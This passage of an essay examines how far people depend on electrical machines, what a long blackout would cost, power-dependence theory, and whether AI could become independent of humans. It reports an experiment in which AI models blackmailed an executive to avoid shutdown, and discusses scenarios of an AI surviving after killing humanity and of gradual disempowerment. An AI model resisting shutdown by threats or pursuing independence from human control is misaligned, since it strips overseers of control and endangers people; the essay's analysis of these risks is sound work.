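But they still use industrial products, including steel hoes, plastic water containers and hand pumps. Lorries bring them grain in bad years, and clinics give their children vaccines that must be kept cold. Many own mobile phones, which they charge at a shop or from a small solar panel. A worldwide loss would gradually take away much of this, and more of their children would die.

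They also have land, tools and skills that suit life without a grid. A family in a tenth-floor flat in São Paulo could not acquire these within a week, nor could most of the 45 percent of humanity who live in cities. The example is good evidence that some people would survive almost any blackout, but it is little help in estimating how many.

### Weeks, months and years

The causes of death would change the longer a total loss lasted. The order below is based on what killed people in real blackouts, the limits of the human body, and the harvest estimates.

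| Time since the power failed | What kills people | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| First days | Failed medical equipment, heat or cold, fumes, thirst | Patients, the very old, people cut off from water |
| Weeks | Dirty water, missed dialysis, missing insulin, then hunger where no food arrives | The chronically ill, infants, residents of large cities |
| Months | Hunger, epidemics, untreated illness and injury, violence over supplies | The urban poor, then almost everyone in places without deliveries |
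| Second year and after | Poor harvests, collapsed trade, worn-out tools and medicine stocks | Countries that import food or farm intensively |

People die after three or four days without water, according to *An assessment of threats to the American power grid*. They can live for one to two months without food, but they have trouble thinking after five days and cannot function after two weeks. Butler's six weeks falls in the middle of the one-to-two-month survival range. This is probably a coincidence, but it fits the professor's story, in which all machine-made food disappears on the first day.

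In a real blackout, shops, homes, warehouses and silos would still hold food, and crops that farmers had already sown and fertilised would keep growing. The drop of up to 48 percent comes only after a full year, when stocks of fuel and fertiliser have run out. It is a serious reason to fear an outage lasting years, but it does not show what would happen within weeks. The exception is a blackout that begins just before harvest in a country whose farmers cannot get diesel, because ripe grain could rot in the fields. Even then, people would have the previous year's stocks to eat first.

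Anyone who thinks civilisation would end within weeks therefore has to base the argument on failures in water, medicine, deliveries and public order. Water is the most urgent. A city whose residents drink from a polluted river can have a cholera outbreak long before it runs out of food, and people weakened by disease die of hunger sooner.

Estimates of total deaths in the United States differ by a factor of about a thousand. If a national blackout killed people at the rate recorded in Puerto Rico over six months, about 290,000 Americans would die. If the 90 percent figure were right, about 300 million would. The first number is surely too low for a total loss lasting a year, because Puerto Rico received food, fuel and generators from outside. The second rests on a comparison with 1860. The commission's more cautious "tens of millions" is plausible if deliveries failed for months, though no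 published calculation supports that either. The death toll would depend heavily on whether people could restore enough water and transport in the first few weeks to reach the food they already had.

The evidence does not support even a rough estimate of deaths worldwide. If industry stopped everywhere for years, hundreds of millions seem likely, and billions are possible.

### Why extinction needs its own argument

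If the 90 percent death toll were correct and applied to every country, about 820 million people would survive, roughly the world's population in the mid-eighteenth century. If 99.99 percent died, 820,000 would remain. Probably no more than a few hundred people first settled New Zealand, and their descendants spread across both main islands.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who claims a disaster would cause human extinction must show why people would fail to stop it, why no group would survive it, and why survivors could not adapt. A blackout alone is very unlikely to kill every group, because it does least harm to the people who depend least on machines. Herders in Mongolia and farmers in the New Guinea highlands would have to do without phones and medicines, but they would still have their animals and gardens.

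Mass death would also leave more supplies for each survivor, at least for a while. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether a collapse of civilisation could lead to extinction, argued in 2020 that this would give survivors time to learn to farm. She judged extinction within a generation very unlikely even if 90 percent of humanity died.

The main doubt concerns whatever caused the blackout, since a nuclear winter or an exceptionally deadly pandemic could also affect people who never had electricity. If either ended the species, the cold or the disease would be the main cause and the loss of machines a secondary one.

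### Could people rebuild?

People could survive for thousands of years after a collapse without regaining what they had lost, so recovery is a separate question from survival. Sienicki and Sienicki call a collapse irreversible only if the capacity for "a viable human civilizational future" is permanently lost. On their account, a civilisation can recover without restoring its former institutions or technology.

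In the milder case, most people are still alive and repairs begin on the first day. Regions with hydroelectric dams could restart small grids and use them to run pumps, workshops and eventually factories. Some places would have power again within days or weeks while others waited years, so recovery would resemble a very slow and uneven black start more than a rebuilding of civilisation.

Recovery after mass death would be much harder, but survivors would have advantages that no earlier society had. They would not need to rediscover germs, electricity or the nitrogen cycle, because printed textbooks explain all three and many survivors would remember the basics. They would also have better seeds than any nineteenth-century farmer had. Cities contain enormous amounts of steel, copper and aluminium, and melting scrap takes far less energy than smelting ore. Some solar panels would keep producing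 electricity for decades.

The best-known argument against recovery is that survivors would lack easily accessible fuel. Britain industrialised on coal that lay near the surface, and people have since extracted much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. In *The Knowledge* (2014), a guide to restarting civilisation, the scientist Lewis Dartnell treats this as a serious obstacle and suggests charcoal, wood gas and water power as substitutes. The philosopher William MacAskill shares this concern in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but thinks recovery would be likely and notes that a good deal of surface coal remains. A shortage would probably slow recovery more than prevent it, because a small population needs much less fuel.

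Specialisation may be the greater difficulty. No single region could make a modern computer chip alone, because it takes thousands of suppliers in many countries. Survivors would have to go back to simpler equipment, such as relays and hand-wound motors, whose makers have mostly retired or died. Many repair manuals exist only as files on computers that would not start. People short of food may also spend their effort fighting over what remains.

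The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in about five years, yet towns, courts and universities carried on. Britain had no comparable plague when Roman rule ended in the early fifth century, but the loss of trade and government led people there to stop minting coins and making pottery on a wheel for about two centuries. A long worldwide blackout would be more like the end of Roman Britain, because it would break trade and government directly. The Britons eventually relearned those crafts from neighbours who had kept them, but after a worldwide loss the nearest such neighbours might be the few regions that had kept a dam running.

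A population of 820 million that grew by 1 percent a year would need about 230 years to reach today's 8.2 billion, or about 115 years at 2 percent. Civilisation could recover before the population did. The world already had railways, telegraphs and power stations in 1900, when it had only about 1.6 billion people.

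## Does dependence give machines power over people?

Many people would die in a long enough blackout, so people do depend on electrical machines. The argument about control also requires premise 4, that anyone who cannot do without something is in its power. A patient at home may be unable to live without a ventilator, yet few would say that the ventilator has power over the patient. They would more readily say that of a landlord who could cut off the patient's electricity.

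### Emerson's theory of power

The American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, set out what has become a standard account of how dependence leads to power. Emerson objected to calling people powerful without naming those they have power over, because the same person may dominate one neighbour and obey another. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's need for A:

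power of A over B = dependence of B on A

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A provides. It falls as it becomes easier for B to get the same thing elsewhere, taking into account what B would have to give up to do so. Emerson left the exact formula for combining these two factors to empirical research.

One of Emerson's examples is a home builder who needs a loan. Suppose the town has only one lender. A builder who badly wants the house will accept a high interest rate and awkward conditions. If a second lender opens, the first loses much of its power, even though the builder wants the house as much as before. A lender also depends on the builder for interest payments, but only slightly if a hundred other people want loans. Emerson called the difference in power between the two sides a power advantage, and described four changes that could reduce it.

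| Change | How it might happen to the builder and the lender |
|---|---|
| The weaker side wants less | The builder decides to go on renting |
| The weaker side finds an alternative | A second lender opens |
| The stronger side comes to want more | The builder's praise gives the lender a prestige it wants to keep |
| The stronger side loses its alternatives | All the town's builders agree to borrow only as a group |

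Emerson's idea of dependence is broad enough to include a child who wants a playmate. When people need a supply to survive, their reserves also affect who has power. A hospital with two weeks of diesel can look for another supplier, while one with a day's worth may have to pay whatever its current supplier asks.

### Butler's servants and masters

The professor in *Erewhon* argued for something like premise 4 ninety years earlier, in reply to critics who said that machines would always be servants. They pointed out that people scrap a machine that is no longer useful, and that a steam engine is only a cheaper kind of horse. The professor answered that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master".

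In the professor's account, this happens through ordinary self-interest. People who use machines wherever it benefits them do better than people who refuse, so nearly everyone uses them. More and more workers then spend their lives looking after machines. The professor lists the miners, coal merchants, train drivers and ships that supply steam engines with fuel, and suspects that more people tend machines than tend other people. Eventually nobody can stop using machines without suffering terribly, as the six-weeks passage illustrates.

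The professor would therefore spare the indispensable machines, but urges people to destroy the rest quickly, "lest they should tyrannise over us even more completely". Destroying them would cause "infinite suffering", but the professor thinks delay would be worse. In Emerson's terms, the professor is advising people to want machines less while they still have alternatives.

The Erewhonians followed the advice, which led to a civil war that is said to have halved the population. The anti-machinists won, after using every modern weapon they could get and inventing several more. They wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineers' books and workshops. Agreeing on a cut-off date took years because people could not decide whether to spare a kind of mangle that washerwomen used. They finally ruled it dangerous and set the limit at 271 years, which just excluded it. The law now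 treats anyone who invents a machine as having typhus, which Erewhon punishes as a crime, like other illnesses.

The novel also includes a rebuttal, in which another Erewhonian author argues that machines are extra limbs kept outside the body, so that a spade lengthens the digger's forearm. On this view, machinery adds to its owner's power. The Erewhonians rank people by horse-power, meaning the weight their money could raise, and the narrator's host, a rich merchant, is worth at least 500,000.

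In *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, a letter to Charles Darwin, Butler explained that he was only trying to show how ingenuity and a little distortion can defend an absurd proposition, so we should not take the professor's opinion for Butler's. But later writers have made much the same argument in earnest.

### Forster and Turing

In *The Machine Stops*, the English novelist E. M. Forster (1909) described a society already controlled by the machine built to serve it. People live underground in identical single rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light and conversation. According to NYU's short note on the story, also titled *The Machine Stops*, Forster wrote it as a reply to one of H. G. Wells's imagined heavens.

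Kuno, the story's rebel, complains that people built the Machine to do their will, but "we cannot make it do our will now". A Central Committee is nominally in charge and announces the major changes, but Forster writes that it only gives way to "some invincible pressure, which came no one knew whither". In one of these changes, it abolishes respirators, the masks that people need to visit the surface. This removes their only alternative to the Machine's air, and everyone except a few lecturers accepts it quietly.

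By then no one understands the whole Machine. When it starts to fail, people complain about mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater, then get used to them. Eventually the repair committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. The Machine later stops and the people underground die, though Kuno has met others who live on the surface.

The British mathematician Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, also expected machines to take over, but for a different reason. In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture in Manchester, he suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could become cleverer by talking to each other, so he thought people should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way Butler described in *Erewhon*.

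The comparison with Butler is rather loose, because Turing's machines take control by being cleverer than people. In the professor's argument about servants, steam engines have power without any intelligence because their owners could not give them up.

### Kaczynski and Joy

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others between 1978 and 1995, connected human dependence on machines with machine intelligence. *The Unabomber's Ethics* recounts that he threatened to intensify the killings unless newspapers printed his manifesto, and that the FBI recommended printing it in the hope of identifying him. The Washington Post (1995) published it that September.

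Kaczynski asks readers to suppose that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people. People would let the machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until the decisions that keep society running were too complex for any human to make. By then people could not switch the machines off, because "turning them off would amount to suicide". He argues that this could happen without people deliberately handing over power or the machines seizing it.

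He also considers what would happen if people kept control. A "tiny elite" would then run the large systems of machines and no longer need anyone else's work. Emerson's equation implies that if the elite does not depend on the rest of humanity, the rest have no power over it, however many they are.

Butler's professor wanted to keep the machines that people cannot do without. Kaczynski thought this compromise could not work, because modern technology is so tightly connected that keeping some of it means keeping most of it. He wanted to destroy the whole industrial system and accepted that the world's population would fall as a result.

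Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read Kaczynski's passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned who had written it only when he turned the page. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, called Kaczynski's actions murderous. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's. But Joy "saw some merit in the reasoning" and felt he had to confront it.

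Joy himself worried less about dependence than about robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines that could copy themselves and get out of control. He proposed that people give up research into the most dangerous technologies, as the United States had given up developing biological weapons.

Joy raised his worries with the computer designer Danny Hillis, who replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis seemed at peace with this, but Butler's professor and Kaczynski expected humanity to lose control through gradual changes that people got used to.

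John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid answered Joy by recalling the 1950s, when enthusiasts predicted a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists predicted a nuclear apocalypse. Neither has happened. That is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, including Joy's, but we cannot tell from it whether dependence leads to power.

### Pumps do not make demands

The main objection to premise 4 is that depending on something gives it power over people only if it can make demands of them. People depend on oxygen more than on any machine, but oxygen cannot give them orders. A city depends on its water pumps in the same way, since a pump cannot demand anything in return for the water. Emerson's definitions support this objection. His actors are always persons or groups, and their power shows only when one of them demands something that another would rather refuse. A pump that breaks down can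 do great harm, but the city cannot get its water back by agreeing to a demand.

Dependence gives power to whoever can withhold the supply, such as the water company, the only manufacturer of a spare part, or a government that can give orders to both. Nobody gains power from our dependence on the open air, because nobody can cut it off. In Forster's underground city, the Central Committee can cut off the air, and it threatens Kuno with "Homelessness", which means leaving him on the surface to die. The workers in Butler's coal mines and railways likewise took their orders from employers, so they served the owners of the steam engines and not, as the professor thought, the engines themselves.

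If people cannot do without something, anyone who can withhold it and set conditions for supplying it has power over them.

A supplier can easily withhold a digital service, as the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy found in July 2025. The European Union had just imposed sanctions on Nayara, almost half of which belongs to the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Microsoft then cut off Nayara's email, Teams messaging and access to its own stored data, although India did not recognise the sanctions and Nayara said it had paid for its licences in full. Nayara went to court in Delhi and arranged email with an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the service about a week after cutting it off. The refinery, which has roughly 8 percent of India's refining capacity, kept running, though at a reduced rate because the sanctions had disrupted its shipping.

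People at Microsoft, not the software, made that decision, under pressure from European governments. But the case is a weak example of power in Emerson's sense, because Microsoft does not appear to have demanded anything from Nayara, and Nayara soon found another way to send email.

A case from March 2025 fits Emerson's definition better. The United States was pressing a reluctant Ukraine to negotiate an end to the war with Russia. It stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and suspended Ukrainian users' access to commercial satellite images on an American government platform. Ukraine could not quickly replace either source. On 11 March, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed its help. The United States had also halted weapons deliveries, so we cannot tell how much the loss of images contributed to Ukraine's decision.

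Governments can do the same to their own citizens, as Iran's did when it cut off the internet during the protests of January 2026. In all three cases, dependence on machines gave power to other people.

### Losing choices without a master

A defender of premise 4 can reply that people may lose control without anyone gaining it. Forster describes this happening through a nameless pressure and Kaczynski through a slow drift, and some researchers now call the AI version gradual disempowerment.

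Emerson offers this reply some support with an example in which power grows without a plan. Two children have only each other to play with until a third moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The child with two friends slowly comes to dominate the child with one, although none of the three need understand what is happening. But the dominant child wants things and gets its way more often, whereas a network of pumps has no wishes for people to give in to.

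Dependence can remove people's options even when nobody wants anything from them. If most customers pay by card, some shops stop taking cash just to save the trouble of counting coins, and a person without a bank account can no longer buy bread there.

Political theorists disagree about whether to call this power. Steven Lukes keeps the word for agents who could have acted differently, while Clarissa Hayward applies it to any social boundary that limits what people can do. The title of their 2008 debate, *Nobody to Shoot?*, echoes John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, in which a farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver sent to knock down his house. The driver explains that he has orders from a bank, which has orders from the East, and that there may be nobody to shoot.

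The disagreement is partly about what a word means, and the farmer loses his house on either definition. The control argument depends more on whether people have lost the option of living without a machine or simply prefer to keep it. Nearly everyone uses electricity, but that cannot settle the question, because people would also use it if they were free to stop. Better evidence would be a case in which people seriously tried to give up a machine and had to go back because they could no longer live without it.

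The evidence on whether people can give up machines is mixed. Germany, which once got about 30 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, closed its last reactors in April 2023. It could do so because it had other sources of electricity. The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people in North America, have followed something like the policy of Butler's professor for a century. Their churches decide which machines to allow, and most forbid a connection to the public grid. But the Amish also use diesel engines and batteries, and rely on their neighbours' hospitals and factories, so they have not shown that a whole society could live this way. No industrial country has tried to give up electricity or computing altogether, so no such attempt has failed either.

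Evidence from lost skills would emerge more slowly. In The Jordan Times' *Fail-safe failures* (2021), the British economic historian Robert Skidelsky describes being unable to leave his block of flats during a power cut because the automatic door and its fail-safe both needed electricity. The concierge, who was outside, eventually opened it by hand. Even in Forster's story, the doors work on a simple hinge that does not need the central power station. Skidelsky fears that people will forget how they used to do things and become helpless in mild emergencies.

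Regular drills could test this. If a utility's staff needed an hour to switch to manual control and ten years later needed a day, they would be losing their alternative even if nobody had decided to give it up. One anecdote about a door cannot show that this is happening across society, but the ITU's experts describe manual methods that have lapsed, which suggests that it is happening in places.

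### When the machine might be an agent

The other reply is that power does need an agent, but machines will not always be as passive as pumps. If an AI system ran a city's water supply, pursued some aim of its own, and could tell officials that the water would stop unless they left it in charge, it would meet Emerson's conditions for power as well as any landlord or lender does. It would not have to be conscious or bear people any ill will.

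AI models have made threats in experiments. In 2025 Anthropic, an American AI company, placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies where they could read and send emails. In one test, the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, and several rival models did so in most of their runs.

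The situations were artificial, and the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being shut down. How models behave on such tests also depends on their training. The experiment shows that an AI model, unlike a pump, can make a conditional threat, but it does not show that the models had lasting aims outside the test. The threat also relied on an embarrassing secret, not on control over a supply that people need to live.

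To support premise 4, researchers would need evidence that an AI system in real use keeps pursuing an aim after its operators have told it to stop, that it controls something vital, and that staff cannot bypass it. If a water company's engineers can disconnect the software and run the pumps by hand, as the staff near Aliquippa did in 2023, the engineers still have the power. A threat to stop the water is also much weaker if the city's water towers can supply people until engineers have replaced the system.

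An AI system would also have to keep running after carrying out a threat, and one that cut off a region's electricity might shut down the data centre it runs on. Emerson's equation applies in both directions, so people have power over an AI system that needs them to generate its electricity and replace its broken parts.

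## How far machines depend on people

AI systems need people for electricity and repairs, and the power this gives people over them will last only as long as the need does. Premise 5 of the control argument holds that machines need people less and less. This is plainly true of computers if it means that each machine needs fewer people, since a new data centre does far more computing per employee than one from 2006. But nobody has shown that all machines together need fewer people. That may be false for now, because companies keep building data centres, and each one needs builders, electricians and new chips.

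The control argument depends on the second meaning. If AI systems could run only while ten million people kept working for them, those people would have power over the systems, no matter how much computing each worker supported.

### What computers need from people

A data centre's technicians replace failed parts and maintain the cooling. Further away, grid operators match supply to demand, crews repair lines after storms, and other workers run the wells and pipelines that feed gas-fired power stations. All of them use spare parts from factories that have their own workers and suppliers.

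Chips have the longest supply chain. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that only a few companies, scattered across the world, can carry out each step in making the most advanced ones. The chain begins in mines such as those at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply most of the very pure quartz used in the crucibles where chipmakers' suppliers melt silicon. Hurricane Helene stopped work there in September 2024. Miners and repair crews restarted production within weeks, a job robots could not have done.

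### What would stop first if people vanished

If everyone disappeared at once and left every machine running, electricity would probably fail first. Automatic controls can balance a grid from second to second, but people keep the boilers supplied with coal and deal with faults. An engineer writing for the American newspaper column *The Straight Dope* estimated that most of North America would be dark within about a day, apart from small areas near hydroelectric dams. This is an expert's guess that can't be tested by experiment.

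A data centre that lost grid power would run on batteries for a few minutes and then on diesel generators. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for a day or two. Most of the world's computing would therefore stop within a few days.

The computers themselves would last much longer if they had power. From 2018 to 2020 Microsoft ran a sealed data centre on the seabed off Orkney, where nobody could reach it to make repairs. After two years, 6 of its 855 servers had failed, compared with 8 of 135 in a similar group on land. The vessel held dry nitrogen instead of air, which probably helped. But its electricity came by cable from the shore, where people maintained the grid.

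AI chips run under heavier loads than most servers. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training on 16,384 chips 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had destroyed one chip, about 1.3 percent would have failed, and at the same rate half would be gone in seven and a half years. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart, but old chips may fail faster than new ones. AI Impacts gives a typical lifetime of five to seven years.

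| Part | How long it might run unattended | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre batteries | Minutes | They run down |
| Most of the grid | Hours to a few days | Faults and lack of fuel |
| Data centre generators | 12 hours to a few days | Lack of diesel |
| Isolated hydroelectric plants, and solar panels with batteries | Weeks to years | Debris, faults and worn parts |
| AI chips that still have power and cooling | Several years | Wear |

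The figures for isolated plants and panels are the least certain, and they apply only to those equipped to run without the grid.

### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a milestone for the end of machines' dependence on people in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defined self-sufficient AI as AI systems that, with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

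To stay switched on, AI systems would need robots to constantly maintain and repair power stations, cables and buildings. To grow, they could at first fit more copies onto the same chips by making their software more efficient. Once those gains ran out, they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, and build new data centres and power plants. Over longer periods they would also have to find new materials as old ones ran short and protect themselves against dangers such as solar storms.

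AI systems might be capable of all this before they were self-sufficient. If people still maintained the power plants and then everyone died, even very capable AI systems might not be able to build and deploy enough robots before the power failed. Cotra expects the gap between capability and self-sufficiency to be short because companies would automate as soon as they could. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

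Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She takes the second forecast to mean that if a plague killed all humans in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep growing for centuries. She expects a period before then when people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody can tell how replaceable they are.

### Lee's much longer forecast

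Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, puts the chance within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. He and Cotra set out their reasons in a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

Lee's forecast draws on his reporting about machines that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus, and they seemed ready to go everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but most places still have no such robots, perhaps because they need engineering work and human upkeep and the profits are thin. Waymo's self-driving taxis also work, but Lee expects them to take years more to replace most taxis.

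Lee doubts that present robots could do most manual work even with perfect software, because their hands don't match human ones, which have a great many touch sensors and can grip something with just enough force to lift it without crushing it. Cotra suspects that robots' main weakness is their software, as it was with self-driving cars. She would like to know whether engineers could make a very good hand for $100 million or do not know how to make one at any price. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* gives her view some support. The test's designer had assumed that a robot would need to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter, but the company Physical Intelligence trained robots to do both by sight alone, from many demonstrations.

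**Repair.** A human body can work for decades and heals many of its own injuries. Lee contrasts this with a prototype machine that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repairs after a few days. He adds that a simpler machine bolted to the floor can often do 90 percent of a task for less money, if a person brings it the parts.

**Scaling up.** Once a good enough robot exists, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion of them. Cotra would extrapolate from the growth in production, as people do with solar panels. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. They will have made a million in about seven years, 10 million in ten, and 100 million in just over thirteen. If output keeps doubling, a hundredfold difference in estimates of how many robots are needed changes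 the date by less than seven years. Whether output keeps doubling matters more, and it depends partly on Lee's point about repair. If robots wore out in a week, few companies would buy them and production would stop growing.

**Tacit knowledge.** Lee thinks it could take decades to restart the world's chip plants if everyone who worked in them disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He argues that thousands of specialists know things nobody has written down, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge, because chips are scarce and automation would let them build more plants. If that doesn't happen, more capable AI systems could relearn the work by reading and experimenting. Lee accepts that new plants would be profitable, but he is unsure how much automation would help if expertise is what's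 scarce.

Cotra does not think machines would need humanoid robots to become independent of people. AI systems in a data centre might instead direct laboratory work that produced tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee finds it plausible that enough intelligence would eventually find such a route, but suspects it would take decades. This part of the disagreement is the hardest to settle with evidence, because no such machine exists and there is no trend to extrapolate.

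Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep them going. She can imagine an intermediate stage in which millions of robots do most of the physical work and only thousands of people do the rest. Lee thinks that stage would need far more people, because the awkward 1 percent of each job, such as crawling under a floor to connect a cable, occurs at a great many sites, and a worker at a mine in Chile cannot also fix a power line in Taiwan.

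Lee's argument is strong because it applies even if robots become very good at most tasks. Automating 99 percent of the work of 30 million people would still leave enough work for 300,000, and the remaining work would probably require more people than that because it would be so scattered.

### What robots could do by late 2026

In July 2026 software was still a serious obstacle for robots. Anthropic found that the leading language models mostly failed at moving a robot's joints directly, and could not control a humanoid at all without a separate controller that engineers had already trained. Google DeepMind's specialised model, Gemini Robotics 2, did better but handled objects clumsily. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that it succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but in only 44 percent of attempts to tie a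 rubbish bag and 36 percent of attempts to screw a bulb in.

Progress then sped up. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, one of the company's robotics staff connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The result was very good after five attempts, according to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026). Since the arm was cheap and the model was new, the improvement came from the software, as Cotra's view would predict.

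Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures progress by the odds that the best system beats an older robot model. Those odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold over the next three months. On precision tasks, they rose 21-fold, after a year in which the company had measured no progress. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot software, also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

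In November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose models control of a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, in ten household and industrial tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The test measures whether a general model can learn a physical task from very little practice, which it would need to do if nobody were left to train it. But a simulated robot never wears out a motor or needs a spare part, so even a perfect score would not answer Lee's concern about repair.

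Google DeepMind tested robots with Mercedes-Benz on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), humanoid Apollo 2 robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. One AI model tracked the job while another moved the arms and hands, and the robots succeeded 96 percent of the time.

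The trial shows that a humanoid can do a useful factory job outside a laboratory, though sorting brackets is much easier than rewiring a substation. The company did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robots made or how fast they worked. If the 96 percent figure is the share of brackets sorted correctly, a robot that handled 500 in a shift would leave about 20 mistakes for someone to correct.

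Robots' bodies have also improved. More than 100 teams entered robots in a 2026 race in Beijing, up from about 20 the year before. Scientific American reports that engineers have got much better at building robots that run long distances without overheating. One of the fastest, made by the phone company Honor, hit a barricade, fell over and stayed down until its handlers stood it up. A Stanford report from earlier in the year, which Ticong discusses in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, found that most companies were still announcing plans and pilots and gave little operating data.

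This evidence favours Cotra on how fast the software would improve, but it is much less relevant to durability, cost and tacit knowledge, the main factors in Lee's forecast. Lee himself compares robotics with language models in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (2026). Language models took about five years to become powerful agents after GPT-3, the 2020 model that first showed their promise. Lee dates robotics' equivalent moment to July 2023, so the same pace would produce very capable robot software around 2028, though building and maintaining the robots could still take decades.

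### Would an AI that killed everyone survive?

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed all of humanity without notice, as some warnings about AI describe, would probably not survive in something like today's world. It would lose the people who run the grid and make its chips, along with knowledge that engineers pass on by working together. The AI might believe it could learn all these jobs, but it would be risking its existence on skills it had never practised.

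An AI could practise running a chip plant or a grid before acting against people, but AI Impacts thinks people would notice this more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. It could also persuade or force skilled workers to help, though it would have to control a great many of them in different countries. The argument that an AI would wait until it no longer needed people assumes that it has long-term goals, which give it a reason to survive. An AI without such goals might have less reason to kill anyone, but it might also destroy itself along with others, as some human murderers do. Dependence on people might therefore lead a far-sighted AI to wait, but it might not stop one that is reckless or mistaken.

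The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has answered a similar argument by imagining the smallest set of machines that might survive. In his scenario, everyone suddenly dies, leaving one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two robots it controls remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres. Each new chip runs another copy of the AI, and the robots repair each other and build more robots from scrap. Solar panels can last 30 years, and Byrnes thinks carefully treated chips could last for decades, so the AI would have time to develop a simpler way of making chips. He suggests drawing the circuits with electron beams, which is far too slow for today's market but needs much simpler machines.

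Byrnes's critic in that exchange argued that power stations would fail before an AI could build anything, but he conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and painfully.

The power supply is manageable. A common AI chip, Nvidia's H100, draws up to 700 watts, while a 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 60 to 80 watts once night and clouds are included. Running one chip continuously would take about ten panels and some batteries. Today's largest models need several chips working together. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, which would take around 150 panels, and a single solar farm has thousands.

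The robots are the weaker part of Byrnes's scenario. They would have to disconnect panels, rewire them, move heavy equipment and repair each other, without anyone to pick them up when they fell. Evidence from 2026 suggests they could not do that yet. But the scenario requires far fewer robots than Cotra's definition suggests, because the AI would start with the chips and panels that people left behind and would not have to run a full industry for many years. The danger could therefore arrive before AI systems had taken over the economy, and AI Impacts' argument would stop being reassuring at that point.

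### Losing influence while people are still needed

People could lose most of their influence long before machines can do without them entirely. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made this case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes a slow loss of control without a machine revolt. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions cannot work without them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who may strike, leave or refuse orders if they are mistreated.

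As AI replaces workers, people have less leverage over the state. A state that collects most of its revenue from automated companies loses less when its citizens stop working, and one with automated police needs fewer people to agree to enforce its laws. People might keep the right to vote but find it harder to enforce the result. Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture, where AI could increasingly write, recommend and discuss the ideas that people live by.

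Each change makes the next one easier. Companies that profit from automation can spend more on lobbying, which can lead to laws that favour further automation. A firm that keeps slower human managers may also lose business to competitors that don't. Kulveit and colleagues think that people could permanently lose their influence in this way, and perhaps eventually their lives, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Forster and Kaczynski imagined this slow drift, and Kulveit and colleagues explain how it could happen. It also follows from Emerson's account of power, in which people have no power if nobody depends on them.

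People who do not work are often well protected. Pensioners in many rich countries, for example, have secure incomes and a good deal of political influence. But they are only a partial guide to a country in which hardly anyone's work is needed, because they once worked, they vote in large numbers, and their countries still need their children's labour.

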